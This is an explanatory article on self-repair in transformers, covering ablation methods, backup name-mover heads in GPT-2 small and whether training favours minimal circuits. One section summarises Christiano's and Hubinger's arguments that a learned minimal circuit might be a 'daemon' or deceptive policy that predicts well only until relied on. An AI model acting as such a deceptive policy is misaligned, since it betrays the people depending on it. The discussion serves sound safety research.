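# Redundant circuits, backup attention heads and self-repair in transformers

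## Background: how a component's importance is measured

In self-repair, disabling one part of a trained language model while it runs changes the model's answer less than researchers would expect from that part's own contribution, because later parts change their output too. The effect occurs in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the individual parts of a trained network do, because much of the field's evidence comes from disabling parts and observing what changes. It also bears on the theoretical question of whether training tends to find the smallest computation that does the job.

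### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

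Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. It starts as a vector that stands for the token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of their models do this.

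One half of each transformer layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from some token positions to others. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the sentence above, a head working at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy the name forward. Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as one block, with a single large matrix applied to their stacked results. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals the sum of separate outputs, one per head, so we can speak of a single head's contribution. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

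The other half is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and writes back a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response. A "component" is anything that writes to the stream, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

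At the last position the model turns the finished stream into logits. It divides the vector by a normalisation factor σ, which is proportional to the vector's length, and compares the result with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Call the stored vector for the right answer *w* and the components' outputs *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, counting the starting vector as one of them. Leaving aside some learned constants,

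logit = *w* · (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / σ = *w* · *c*₁/σ + *w* · *c*₂/σ + … + *w* · *c*ₙ/σ

So the logit is a sum with one term per component, and each term looks like that component's share of the credit. There is a catch in σ. It depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component changes σ, and through σ every other term. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with this by holding σ at the value it has in the undisturbed run, and with σ fixed the sum is exact. Once somebody intervenes on the model it no longer has to be. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds up the terms of selected heads in the same way but does not assume that the total equals the effect of intervening on them, because both the normalisation and the responses of later components can be nonlinear. (The normalisation turns out to be one of the causes of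 self-repair.)

### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run and letting the rest of the model continue with the replacement. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups all of these as total ablation, as opposed to partial methods such as adding random noise, which modify the original output without fully replacing it.

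The choice of replacement value can matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, and removing it does damage unrelated to the information the component carries. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. But a mean keeps whatever is the same across the reference set. Every sentence in their task repeats one of the names, so an average over those sentences would still carry the signal that a name has occurred twice. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to remove that signal.

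Resample ablation has the advantage of using an output the component actually produces, though any single replacement may be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, the ablated layer's contribution to the answer fell to about zero, but it varied widely between replacements.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that all these methods are uncontrolled versions of one operation. They pair a true statement with a matching false one and set a component's activation anywhere on the line between its values on the two prompts. At +1 the component has its normal value, and at −1 it has its value from the partner prompt. At 0 it is midway between them and carries no information about which of the two prompts the model was given. Zero and mean ablation land at different points on this line for different prompts. If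 that is right, two people who have both "ablated the component" may have removed quite different amounts of its signal, so their results are not directly comparable. The difference may not always matter in practice. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

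A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the answer's logit by itself, which is its own term in the sum above. A researcher can measure it from a single run, without intervening on the model. McGrath and colleagues describe a causal version, in which the researcher replaces the component's output, holds every other component at its original value, and measures how much the logit changes. To measure the total effect, the researcher ablates the component, lets everything after it respond, and compares the logit before and after.

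A component's direct and total effects can differ for reasons other than self-repair. A head that works on an early word in the sentence has no direct effect on the next token, because the logits are computed from the stream at the last position and a later head must first move the information there. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, ablating early layers had large total effects although those layers had almost no direct effect. A small direct effect therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

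Ablating a component removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later components that depend on its output. One would therefore expect the total damage to be at least as large as the direct effect, and usually larger. McGrath and colleagues expected this too, but found that the total damage was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and most prompts.

The expectation can fail, though, because it assumes that later components' responses to an earlier one's output help the answer, or at least do not hurt it. If a later component normally responds to an earlier one by subtracting from the answer, removing the earlier one also removes that subtraction, so the damage is smaller than the earlier component's direct effect.

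Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a number:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect, the answer's logit after ablation minus its logit before, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. They use resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement output rarely favours the right answer, so the new direct effect is near zero and ΔDE is roughly the negative of the original direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, so ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit drops by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means changes elsewhere in the model have made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 that was lost.

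A self-repair figure means little without the sign of the component's direct effect. Suppose a head lowers the right answer's logit, with a direct effect of −0.4 (all figures here are made up). Removing it should raise the logit by 0.4. If the logit rises by only 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and this is compensation, because the rest of the model has offset most of the removal's effect. Now suppose the logit falls by 0.8 when the earlier head, with a direct effect of +0.5, is removed. The formula again gives −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, but here later components have lowered the logit further. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage", the ordinary result that everyone expected, and do not count it as self-repair.

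Compensation can also exceed the head's contribution. If the head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it raises the logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, and the model does better on that token without the head. Rushing and Nanda see this on some tokens.

Several details of the measurement affect how far the published figures can be trusted. Both teams shift the logits so that they average zero across the vocabulary, because a uniform rise in all of them would otherwise look like repair even though it changes no probability. Rushing and Nanda average over the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest, because most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens and the rest is mostly noise. Repair as a percentage of the direct effect is a rough measure, because the percentage becomes very large when the direct effect is close to zero. Rushing and Nanda had to cap it at 0 and 100%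 to get usable averages.

Comparing models is harder still. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses much the same measure, the gap between the model's actual output and a baseline in which nothing responds to the ablation. But its experiments remove different amounts of contribution from different models, so the gaps can't be used to rank the models by self-repair.

A more basic limit is that the formula measures only direct effects. If a head matters because a later head uses its output, and a third head supplies the same information instead, the formula is not designed to detect that. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such cases. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading contributions directly from the logits becomes less reliable the further a component is from the end of the model. They think this is why all the compensating components found before their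 work are in late layers. Calling the effect "repair" also goes beyond what a subtraction can show, since a figure of 0.3 could equally come from a dormant component becoming active or from a component that had been opposing the head and stopped.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

Most of this work grew out of the search for circuits, and the word has two senses that are easy to run together.

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean the set of components responsible for one behaviour of a network, which can be called a task circuit. Wang and colleagues isolated one of the best known, the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick "Mary" in the sentence above, and found the first backup heads in the process. The circuit has 26 attention heads. They report it as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token position. Counted simply as heads, it is 26 out of 144, or 18%. Their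 circuit analysis left the MLP layers intact, but when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore only part of what the model needs for this task. Wang and colleagues also test the circuit for "minimality", by which they mean that it contains no components irrelevant to the task. This is a standard for their description of the model, and meeting it does not show whether a smaller network could do the same thing.

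The size of a task circuit can be a parameter that the researcher chooses. Li and Subramani score every component on each example, keep the top K%, with K anywhere from 1 to 30, and define the circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. The scoring method also affects which components are included. Two standard methods gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while circuits for two different tasks, scored by the same method, had an overlap of 0.56.

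In complexity theory, "circuit" has a different meaning. It is the whole computation from input to output, built out of simple operations called gates, and its size is the total number of gates. Many circuits compute the same function, and theorists want to know how small the smallest one is. For a neural network, one might count active weights instead of gates. *Open question*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the word in this sense when it discusses whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain something with aims of its own.

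We can't infer anything about size in the theorist's sense from a small task circuit. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains 26 heads, which leaves 118 outside it. Those 118 may all be needed for other kinds of text, in which case the network is about as small as a network with its abilities could be. Or a much smaller network might be able to do the same things without most of them. Finding a 26-head circuit is consistent with both possibilities.

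The smallest circuit for a function has no spare parts, because removing one would leave an even smaller circuit that computes the same function. Trained transformers do seem to have spare parts, since other components can make up for much of a head's contribution when researchers disable it. This may mean that training does not favour the smallest circuit, or that these parts are less redundant than they look.

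## The view that training favours the smallest circuit

How much redundant components count against this view depends on how strong a version of it is meant. Joe Carlsmith writes that discussions of simplicity in training are often "problematically vague", both about what simplicity means and about the sense in which training selects for it. The idea that training favours small circuits is vague in the same way. It could mean at least three different claims, which make different predictions about redundant components.

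### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of this view is that training returns the smallest circuit that fits the training data. This implies that a trained network has no spare parts, so a single component that no training example needs would refute it. There is also a computational reason to doubt it. Finding the smallest circuit for a given function is an old problem in complexity theory, and Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, quotes the assessment that "no known algorithm significantly improves over brute-force search". Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the loss, would have to solve this problem routinely. That would be surprising but not impossible, since the functions that networks learn may be easy cases.

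A more moderate version treats training as if it started from a prior, a weighting of the possible functions before any data come in. Each function gets a weight of about 2^(−size), where size is the number of gates in its smallest circuit, so every extra gate halves the weight. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) constructs a prior of this type for very small functions, counting only two-input AND gates and not inversions. By that count, AND needs one gate and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) needs three, so with weights of 2^(−size), XOR gets a quarter of the weight of AND. For functions this small, a solver can find the smallest circuit by checking whether any circuit with zero gates computes the function, then one gate, then two, and so on. The first circuit it finds is provably the smallest.

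If this prior weights functions, it predicts nothing about spare gates, because it concerns which function the network computes and not how the network computes it. If it weights circuits, a circuit with *k* spare gates is 2^(−*k*) times as likely as the same circuit without them. There are many ways to add spare gates, which partly offsets the penalty.

In the weakest version of this view, training only tends to favour smaller circuits. This predicts fewer redundant components than there would be without that tendency, so testing it requires a comparison, for example between the same network early and late in training. This version's weakness is that it rules out so little, and finding a backup head in GPT-2 doesn't refute it.

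### Minimal circuits and speed priors

Much of the interest in smallest circuits comes from AI safety, especially Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018). A search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past may turn up what Christiano calls a daemon, a program with its own aims that predicts well only because the search keeps good predictors. It may stop predicting well after people have come to rely on it. Christiano suspects that the smallest Boolean circuit for a problem is never a daemon. If a daemon concludes by reasoning that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from the conclusion. This is hard to prove because a daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit from it. If he is right, a strong enough preference for small circuits would keep daemons out.

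Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that the smallest circuit for a task may be deceptive. For some families of tasks, such as classifying an image given a set of labelled examples, the minimal circuit may itself do machine learning, searching for a policy and then running it. The fastest search need not find the smallest policy. If the search finds a deceptive policy for even one task in the family, the family can be merged into a single large task whose minimal circuit is deceptive on some input. The argument is explicitly conditional, and a commenter doubted its premise, arguing that minimality should strip out the search, like any other extraneous computation, and leave good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

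Neither post claims that training finds the smallest circuit. Christiano says his question matters little in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong simplicity prior. His example is weight sharing, where a network uses the same weights in many places. A transformer applies the same MLP layer at every token position, which makes the computation shorter to describe but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

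Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) contrasts simplicity priors, which favour programs that are short to write down, with speed priors, which favour programs that take little computation to run. Hubinger classes penalties on circuit size and circuit depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) as speed priors, along with penalties on a program's running time. The grouping makes sense because a loop that runs a million times is a short program, but a circuit has no loops and needs a million copies of the loop's body.

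A commenter objected that calling circuit size and depth speed priors "seems pretty nonstandard", especially when the post contrasts them with simplicity. The objection looks right for size, and Hubinger concedes much of it in the post. He writes that the number of gates is a type of description length, so a circuit-size penalty contains an implicit simplicity prior. Depth is different because a lookup table that stores every answer is enormous but shallow. A strong enough penalty on depth therefore leads to memorisation, whereas a penalty on size counts every entry in the table. The distinction also matters for spare heads, because one that works alongside others in the same layer adds to a circuit's size but not to its depth.

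*Musings on the Speed Prior* also contains an empirical objection to the idea. In experiments on "double descent", researchers train larger and larger models on the same data. Performance on new data first improves, then gets worse until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then improves again. The smallest model that fits the data is therefore about the worst one to pick. The commenter replied that these experiments vary the width of the network, which hardly affects its speed. That may defend a preference for shallow networks, but not a preference for small ones. A better reply is that the size of the network isn't the size of the circuit it learns, since a very wide network can learn a small computation. Double descent is a good reason not to train small networks, but it doesn't show whether training a large one tends to produce a small circuit.

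### Simple functions take up more of the parameter space

The usual training loss has no term that penalises the number of gates in a circuit. The architecture fixes the amount of arithmetic in advance, and training only changes the weights. Any preference for small circuits must therefore arise indirectly, possibly through the relation between a network's weights and the function it computes.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) set the weights of networks at random and looked at which functions resulted. The networks computed Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to true or false. As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) summarises the finding, the probability of getting a function *f* tracks 2^(−K̃(*f*)), where K̃ measures complexity by how far a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm can shorten a description of the function. The pattern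 held for different ways of drawing the random weights.

This bias carries over to learning if one treats training as Bayesian inference. The data rule out every function that doesn't fit them, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. If two functions both fit, and one has a K̃ of 20 and the other a K̃ of 30, the simpler one is about a thousand times (2^10) as probable.

Why simple functions come up so often is less certain. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* gives the usual explanation, that exponentially more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. Its author, Lucius, warns that the slides behind it are oversimplified and not rigorous. The intuition is that a simple function needs only some of the weights, and the others can take many values without changing the output. If that is right, it has an odd consequence for the present question.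 Simple functions are common *because* they leave much of the network idle, and nothing in the argument pushes the idle weights to zero. One would expect a simple function in an untidy network. (Idle weights aren't backup heads, of course, which do useful work when another head fails.)

This result also does not establish a prior over circuit sizes, because Lempel-Ziv complexity can differ greatly from circuit size. A cipher with a fixed key has a modest circuit, but its output looks random, so a Lempel-Ziv compressor cannot shorten it. Mingard and colleagues also varied the prior by moving their networks between an "ordered" and a "chaotic" regime, so the bias depends on the network's setup.

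*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view from trained networks. It compares learning to sending someone the data in two parts, first a description of a rule and then whatever the rule fails to predict. The best rule minimises the total length. With few data, a crude shortcut does best. A complex rule does better only once there are enough data for its more accurate predictions to save more length than its longer description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple to complex features along the same trajectory as an ideal compressor of this kind. This is good evidence that networks lean towards features with short descriptions. But the evidence concerns which features a network uses, and a network could compute one simple feature with several redundant heads.

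### A circuit prior for Bayesian learning

The most direct claim about circuit size is in *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a short post with slides from a talk by Kaarel on joint work with Dmitry Vaintrob. According to the post, Bayesian learning with neural networks has a circuit prior, even when the networks have far more parameters than they need. A network that learns this way needs little data to learn any function that some small circuit computes. The result holds for "certain scalings of the prior", presumably particular ways of setting the spread of the random weights as the network grows, and comes with "various other important caveats", which the post does not list.

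A circuit prior would save data because it limits a learner's total loss. If a Bayesian learner gives the right function a prior weight of 2^(−2000), it can lose at most 2,000 bits over all its predictions. A coin-flip guess on a yes-or-no question loses one bit, so the learner has to be predicting well after a few thousand examples, however many possible inputs there are.

A commenter tested the claim on the XOR of 1,000 input bits, a function with about 2,000 gates that is true when an odd number of the bits are true. The discussion's short answer to whether a network of reasonable size could learn it was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent". Gradient descent can't find this small circuit because getting some of the bits right gives no sign of progress. This one example is enough to show that a circuit prior for Bayesian learning does not transfer to ordinary training in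 general.

A longer reply considers adding the XORs of smaller groups of bits to the training target. The impossibility proofs then no longer apply, and gradient descent succeeds in practice. In one experiment with 16 bits, the network first learned XORs of 4 and 8 bits in its early layers and then combined them. Gradient descent seems to need a series of steps that each reduce the loss, and a rival view, the "low-hanging fruit prior", starts from this idea.

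Nobody trains language models by Bayesian learning, but a comment on *Simple versus short* explains why theorems are proved about it. Bayes' rule determines the probability of each setting of the weights from the data and the model alone, while for gradient descent one would have to add up all the paths that training could take. *From SLT to AIT* uses the same simplification to derive a bound on the prediction error of Bayesian neural networks that holds even when new data come from a different distribution.

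The condition about scalings matters even within Bayesian learning. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* considers one standard way of making a network infinitely wide. Its author thinks that, in this limit, Bayesian learning of Boolean functions amounts to fitting a weighted sum of XORs, much as one might fit a polynomial to a curve, and that this is nothing like a circuit prior. The author warns that the calculation is loose and might be wrong.

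### Grokking and the cost of large weights

The best evidence about gradient descent itself is older and comes from networks that learn arithmetic. In 2021 researchers noticed that a small network can reach perfect accuracy on its training data while failing on new examples, and then, after much more training, quite suddenly get the new examples right too. They called this grokking. It is puzzling because a network that already gets every training example right seems to have nothing left to learn.

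Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by the cost of large weights. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training objective had two terms:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ is the vector of all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, is its length. The second term is weight decay, which is commonly used in training to penalise large weights, and α sets its strength.

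Once the network answers every training question correctly, training can still lower the prediction error by scaling up the logits, which makes the correct answers more confident. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where the two effects balance. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it needs little parameter norm to produce a logit of a given size. If the network contains two mechanisms that both fit the training data, moving norm from the less efficient one to the more efficient one lowers the total loss.

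In modular addition, one of the mechanisms memorises the training pairs. The other converts the numbers to angles and adds the angles. It gives each candidate answer *c* a logit that is a sum of terms of the form cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)). These terms all reach their maximum when *c* is correct, so the method works for every pair of numbers. Memorisation is quicker to learn, so it dominates at first. The general method develops slowly, and as it grows, weight norm shifts to it from memorisation. Performance on new examples then jumps.

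Training favours the general method only if that method is more efficient than memorising, which depends on the amount of data. Each additional example is one more thing to memorise, but the general method already handles it. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed more parameter norm to reach the same logits, while networks that used the general method did not.

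There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. To test this, they took networks that had already grokked and kept training them on a small part of the data. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new examples collapsed when the dataset was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold, as the theory predicted. They also trained 200 networks on datasets somewhat above the estimated critical size. At least six settled at an intermediate accuracy on new examples, as expected if both mechanisms were at work.

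This is impressive evidence that training can favour efficient circuits, because the theory predicted effects that nobody had reported before. One of the paper's theorems bears directly on whether training keeps redundant circuits. Suppose several mechanisms give identical logits on the training data, mechanism *i* needs norm *P*ᵢ to produce logits of standard size, and scaling its output by *w*ᵢ changes the norm it needs to *w*ᵢ^(1/κ) · *P*ᵢ. Here κ describes how quickly the output grows with the network's weights. (In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ.) If κ is 2 or more, the setting with the lowest loss has *w*ᵢ = 0 for every mechanism that needs more norm than the most efficient one. If κ is below 2, every mechanism keeps a nonzero *w*ᵢ, proportional to *P*ᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In the paper's simulation, κ is 1.2 and memorising needs twice the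 norm of the general method, so by the formula *w*ᵢ for the memorising mechanism should be an eighth of its value for the general one.

Training that favours efficiency can therefore remove redundant mechanisms or keep them all, depending on how outputs scale with weights. Varma and colleagues do not claim to know which case holds in real networks, though the six intermediate runs suggest that mixtures occur.

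Other results count against the strongest version of the minimal-circuit claim, because a procedure that always found the most efficient circuit would not depend on where it started. The efficiency of the general method varied considerably between runs. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits implement the same algorithm with different efficiency, and that the random starting weights determine which one gradient descent finds. A network that had already grokked could also keep about 70% accuracy on new examples with 800 to 1,000 training examples, while one that started from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy.

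The theory also has two acknowledged limits. Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must be able to have the same effect. Language models also contain many mechanisms, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that do not divide cleanly into an efficient general one and an inefficient memorising one.

### From small weights to small circuits

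Efficiency in this sense is measured by parameter norm, whereas the minimal-circuit claim concerns the number of gates. The most serious recent attempt to connect the two is Jacot's paper on residual networks, which have a residual stream like a transformer's but no attention heads.

Jacot defines a measure of a network's complexity that is, in its simplified form, a sum over all the weights:

R = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

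Each weight θᵢ contributes its size multiplied by how strongly the network's output *f* responds to it. A low total means the network can be pruned heavily. For the more complicated measure that the proofs require, Jacot shows that about R²/ε² connections are enough to reproduce the output to within an error of ε, however large the original network was. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The small pruned network translates into a small Boolean circuit. Conversely, Jacot proves that a function with small circuits has a residual network with low complexity.

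Together, the two results mean that minimising the measure approximately minimises circuit size, but the approximation is loose. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows one with about a million. Jacot thinks part of this gap may be an artefact of the proof and part may be fundamental.

The result applies to functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot infers from published measurements of language models that they are far into this regime. In this regime, the functions of limited complexity form a roughly convex set, so a blend of two such functions is not much more complex than the two it came from. This gives some hope that a gradual method could find small circuits, even though in general only brute force seems to work.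 But Jacot leaves proving that gradient descent finds them as a future goal. Weight decay also penalises a different quantity, the sum of the squared weights.

The theorem allows for spare parts in a trained network, although the word "minimal" suggests there would be none. In a network with low complexity in Jacot's sense, most of the connections could be removed with little effect. The small circuit is what would remain after this pruning, which training need not have done.

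### Noise that simplifies networks

Gradient descent may also simplify networks even without a penalty on their weights. In practice, each update uses a small random batch of the training data, so the updates are noisy. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise can pull a network towards settings with fewer distinct neurons.

Chen and colleagues use the term "invariant set" for a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it enters. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then for most common types of neuron their updates are also zero, so the neuron stays inactive. Similarly, if two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical.

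Noise can pull a network towards an invariant set because, near the set, the random changes shrink in proportion to the distance from it, so they act like percentage changes. A quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends up at 75% of where it started, and repeated percentage changes that average to zero still shrink a quantity towards zero. If the loss pushes a weight away from zero at a rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, the weight still shrinks towards zero when ζ²/2 is greater than μ. Noise can therefore trap a network at a point where the training loss isn't at a minimum. Higher learning rates make the noise stronger.

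Chen and colleagues tested this by training two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and comparing the weights of neurons within each layer. Several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. Staying at a high learning rate for longer also left fewer, and it improved accuracy on new images. In VGG-16, distinct neurons dropped sharply where the architecture doubles the number of channels from 256 to 512, as if the extra capacity had gone unused. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects, which the simple theory doesn't explain.

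This is the clearest case of gradient descent itself producing a network less complex than the architecture allows, and it supports the weakest version of the claim. But only the dead neurons make the circuit smaller. The clusters consist of copies, and a count of gates would still include every copy, so the process that simplifies the network also produces duplicates.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. Chen and colleagues left transformers out for simplicity, though they say that much of their theory would apply directly. Transformers do have the symmetry behind the trap. Swapping two attention heads in the same layer doesn't change what the model computes, so two identical heads would receive identical updates and stay identical. But the experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show whether noise ever draws two different heads toward identical weights.

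## The view that transformers carry spare parts

The evidence for spare parts starts with a 2022 experiment on GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues disabled the three attention heads that seemed to produce the model's answer on a simple task. The model still answered almost as well as before, because the outputs of other heads had changed. The natural interpretation is that a trained transformer contains components that do little until another one fails.

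### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The task is called indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small's attention heads do roughly this.

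They found the heads by working backwards from the answer using path patching. To test whether a head affects the logits directly, they ran the model on a normal sentence and again on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the normal sentence with the head's output from the second run, holding all other heads at their original outputs so that the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP layers. If the logit difference fell, the head had been favouring the right name. They tried this on every head, then repeated the method one step further back to find the heads that influence those already found.

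The circuit's computation starts at the second "John". Three *duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Four *induction heads* get the same information by another route. They rely on two *previous token heads*, which mark the word after the first "John" as coming after "John". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to the word with that mark.

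Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) then carry the result from the second "John" to the final "to", where they steer later heads away from "John". They mostly pass on a position. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position signal, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Replacing the information about which name to avoid with a random name lowered it only to 2.45.

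Finally, three *name mover heads* at the final "to" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the answer. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed other names directly through the heads' weights. More than 95% of the time, the input name was among the top five output tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two further heads, the *negative name movers*, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model hedge, so that it loses less when it is wrong. (Later work on copy suppression gave a fuller account of these heads.)

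### The backup heads

These classes contain 18 of the circuit's 26 heads. Wang and colleagues found the other eight by accident. Most of the classes had several heads doing similar work, so they wanted to check that they had not missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

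Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers still disabled. Heads that had previously contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. They took the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and named them *backup name mover heads*. They describe the choice as arbitrary and say the circuit's behaviour does not depend much on exactly which heads are included.

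Four of the eight backup heads behave much like the ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and makes the model less likely to predict it. If training had built these heads to replace the name movers, one might expect them to behave more alike.

Part of the compensation also came from the two negative name movers, which normally lower the right answer's logit. Once the name movers were removed, they lowered it less, and one began to raise it. The 5% figure gives the size of the total recovery but doesn't separate this contribution from that of the backup heads.

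In 2026 Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the test on the same model in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, initially 2.57, by 0.28, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. If each head contributed independently, the damage would add up. One would expect an excess of this size if either group can do much of the other's work, because removing only one group would then do little damage.

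Gong and colleagues also used the idea to search for backups. They ablated each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone and 50% for chance. The 94% figure partly reflects agreement between two similar methods, since Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by examining the model after removing the name movers.

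Two of their controls are more informative. In the first, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. In the second, they removed the name movers while holding the highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell sharply, which means that the change in those heads' output accounts for much of the recovery.

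### What "complete" and "minimal" mean for the circuit

The backup heads made it hard to say when an explanation of the model is finished, because a circuit without them can do the task as well as the full model and still leave out heads the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit in three ways. In these tests, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is the average logit difference when everything outside a given set of heads is knocked out.

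The first test, faithfulness, measures how close *F*(*C*) is to *F*(*M*). With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit with no backup heads, no negative heads and fewer of the early heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. The backup heads are evidently not needed for the task as long as the name movers work.

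Completeness is the test designed to catch missing backups. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. To see why this helps, suppose that a model runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either one works. Someone who finds only the first circuit has a faithful explanation. But if they remove that circuit from both, their explanation has nothing left, whereas the model still answers correctly.

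There are too many sets *K* to test them all. The discrepancy was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximize it found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set it found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what such mixed sets had in common. Their circuit therefore omits much of the model's backup machinery.

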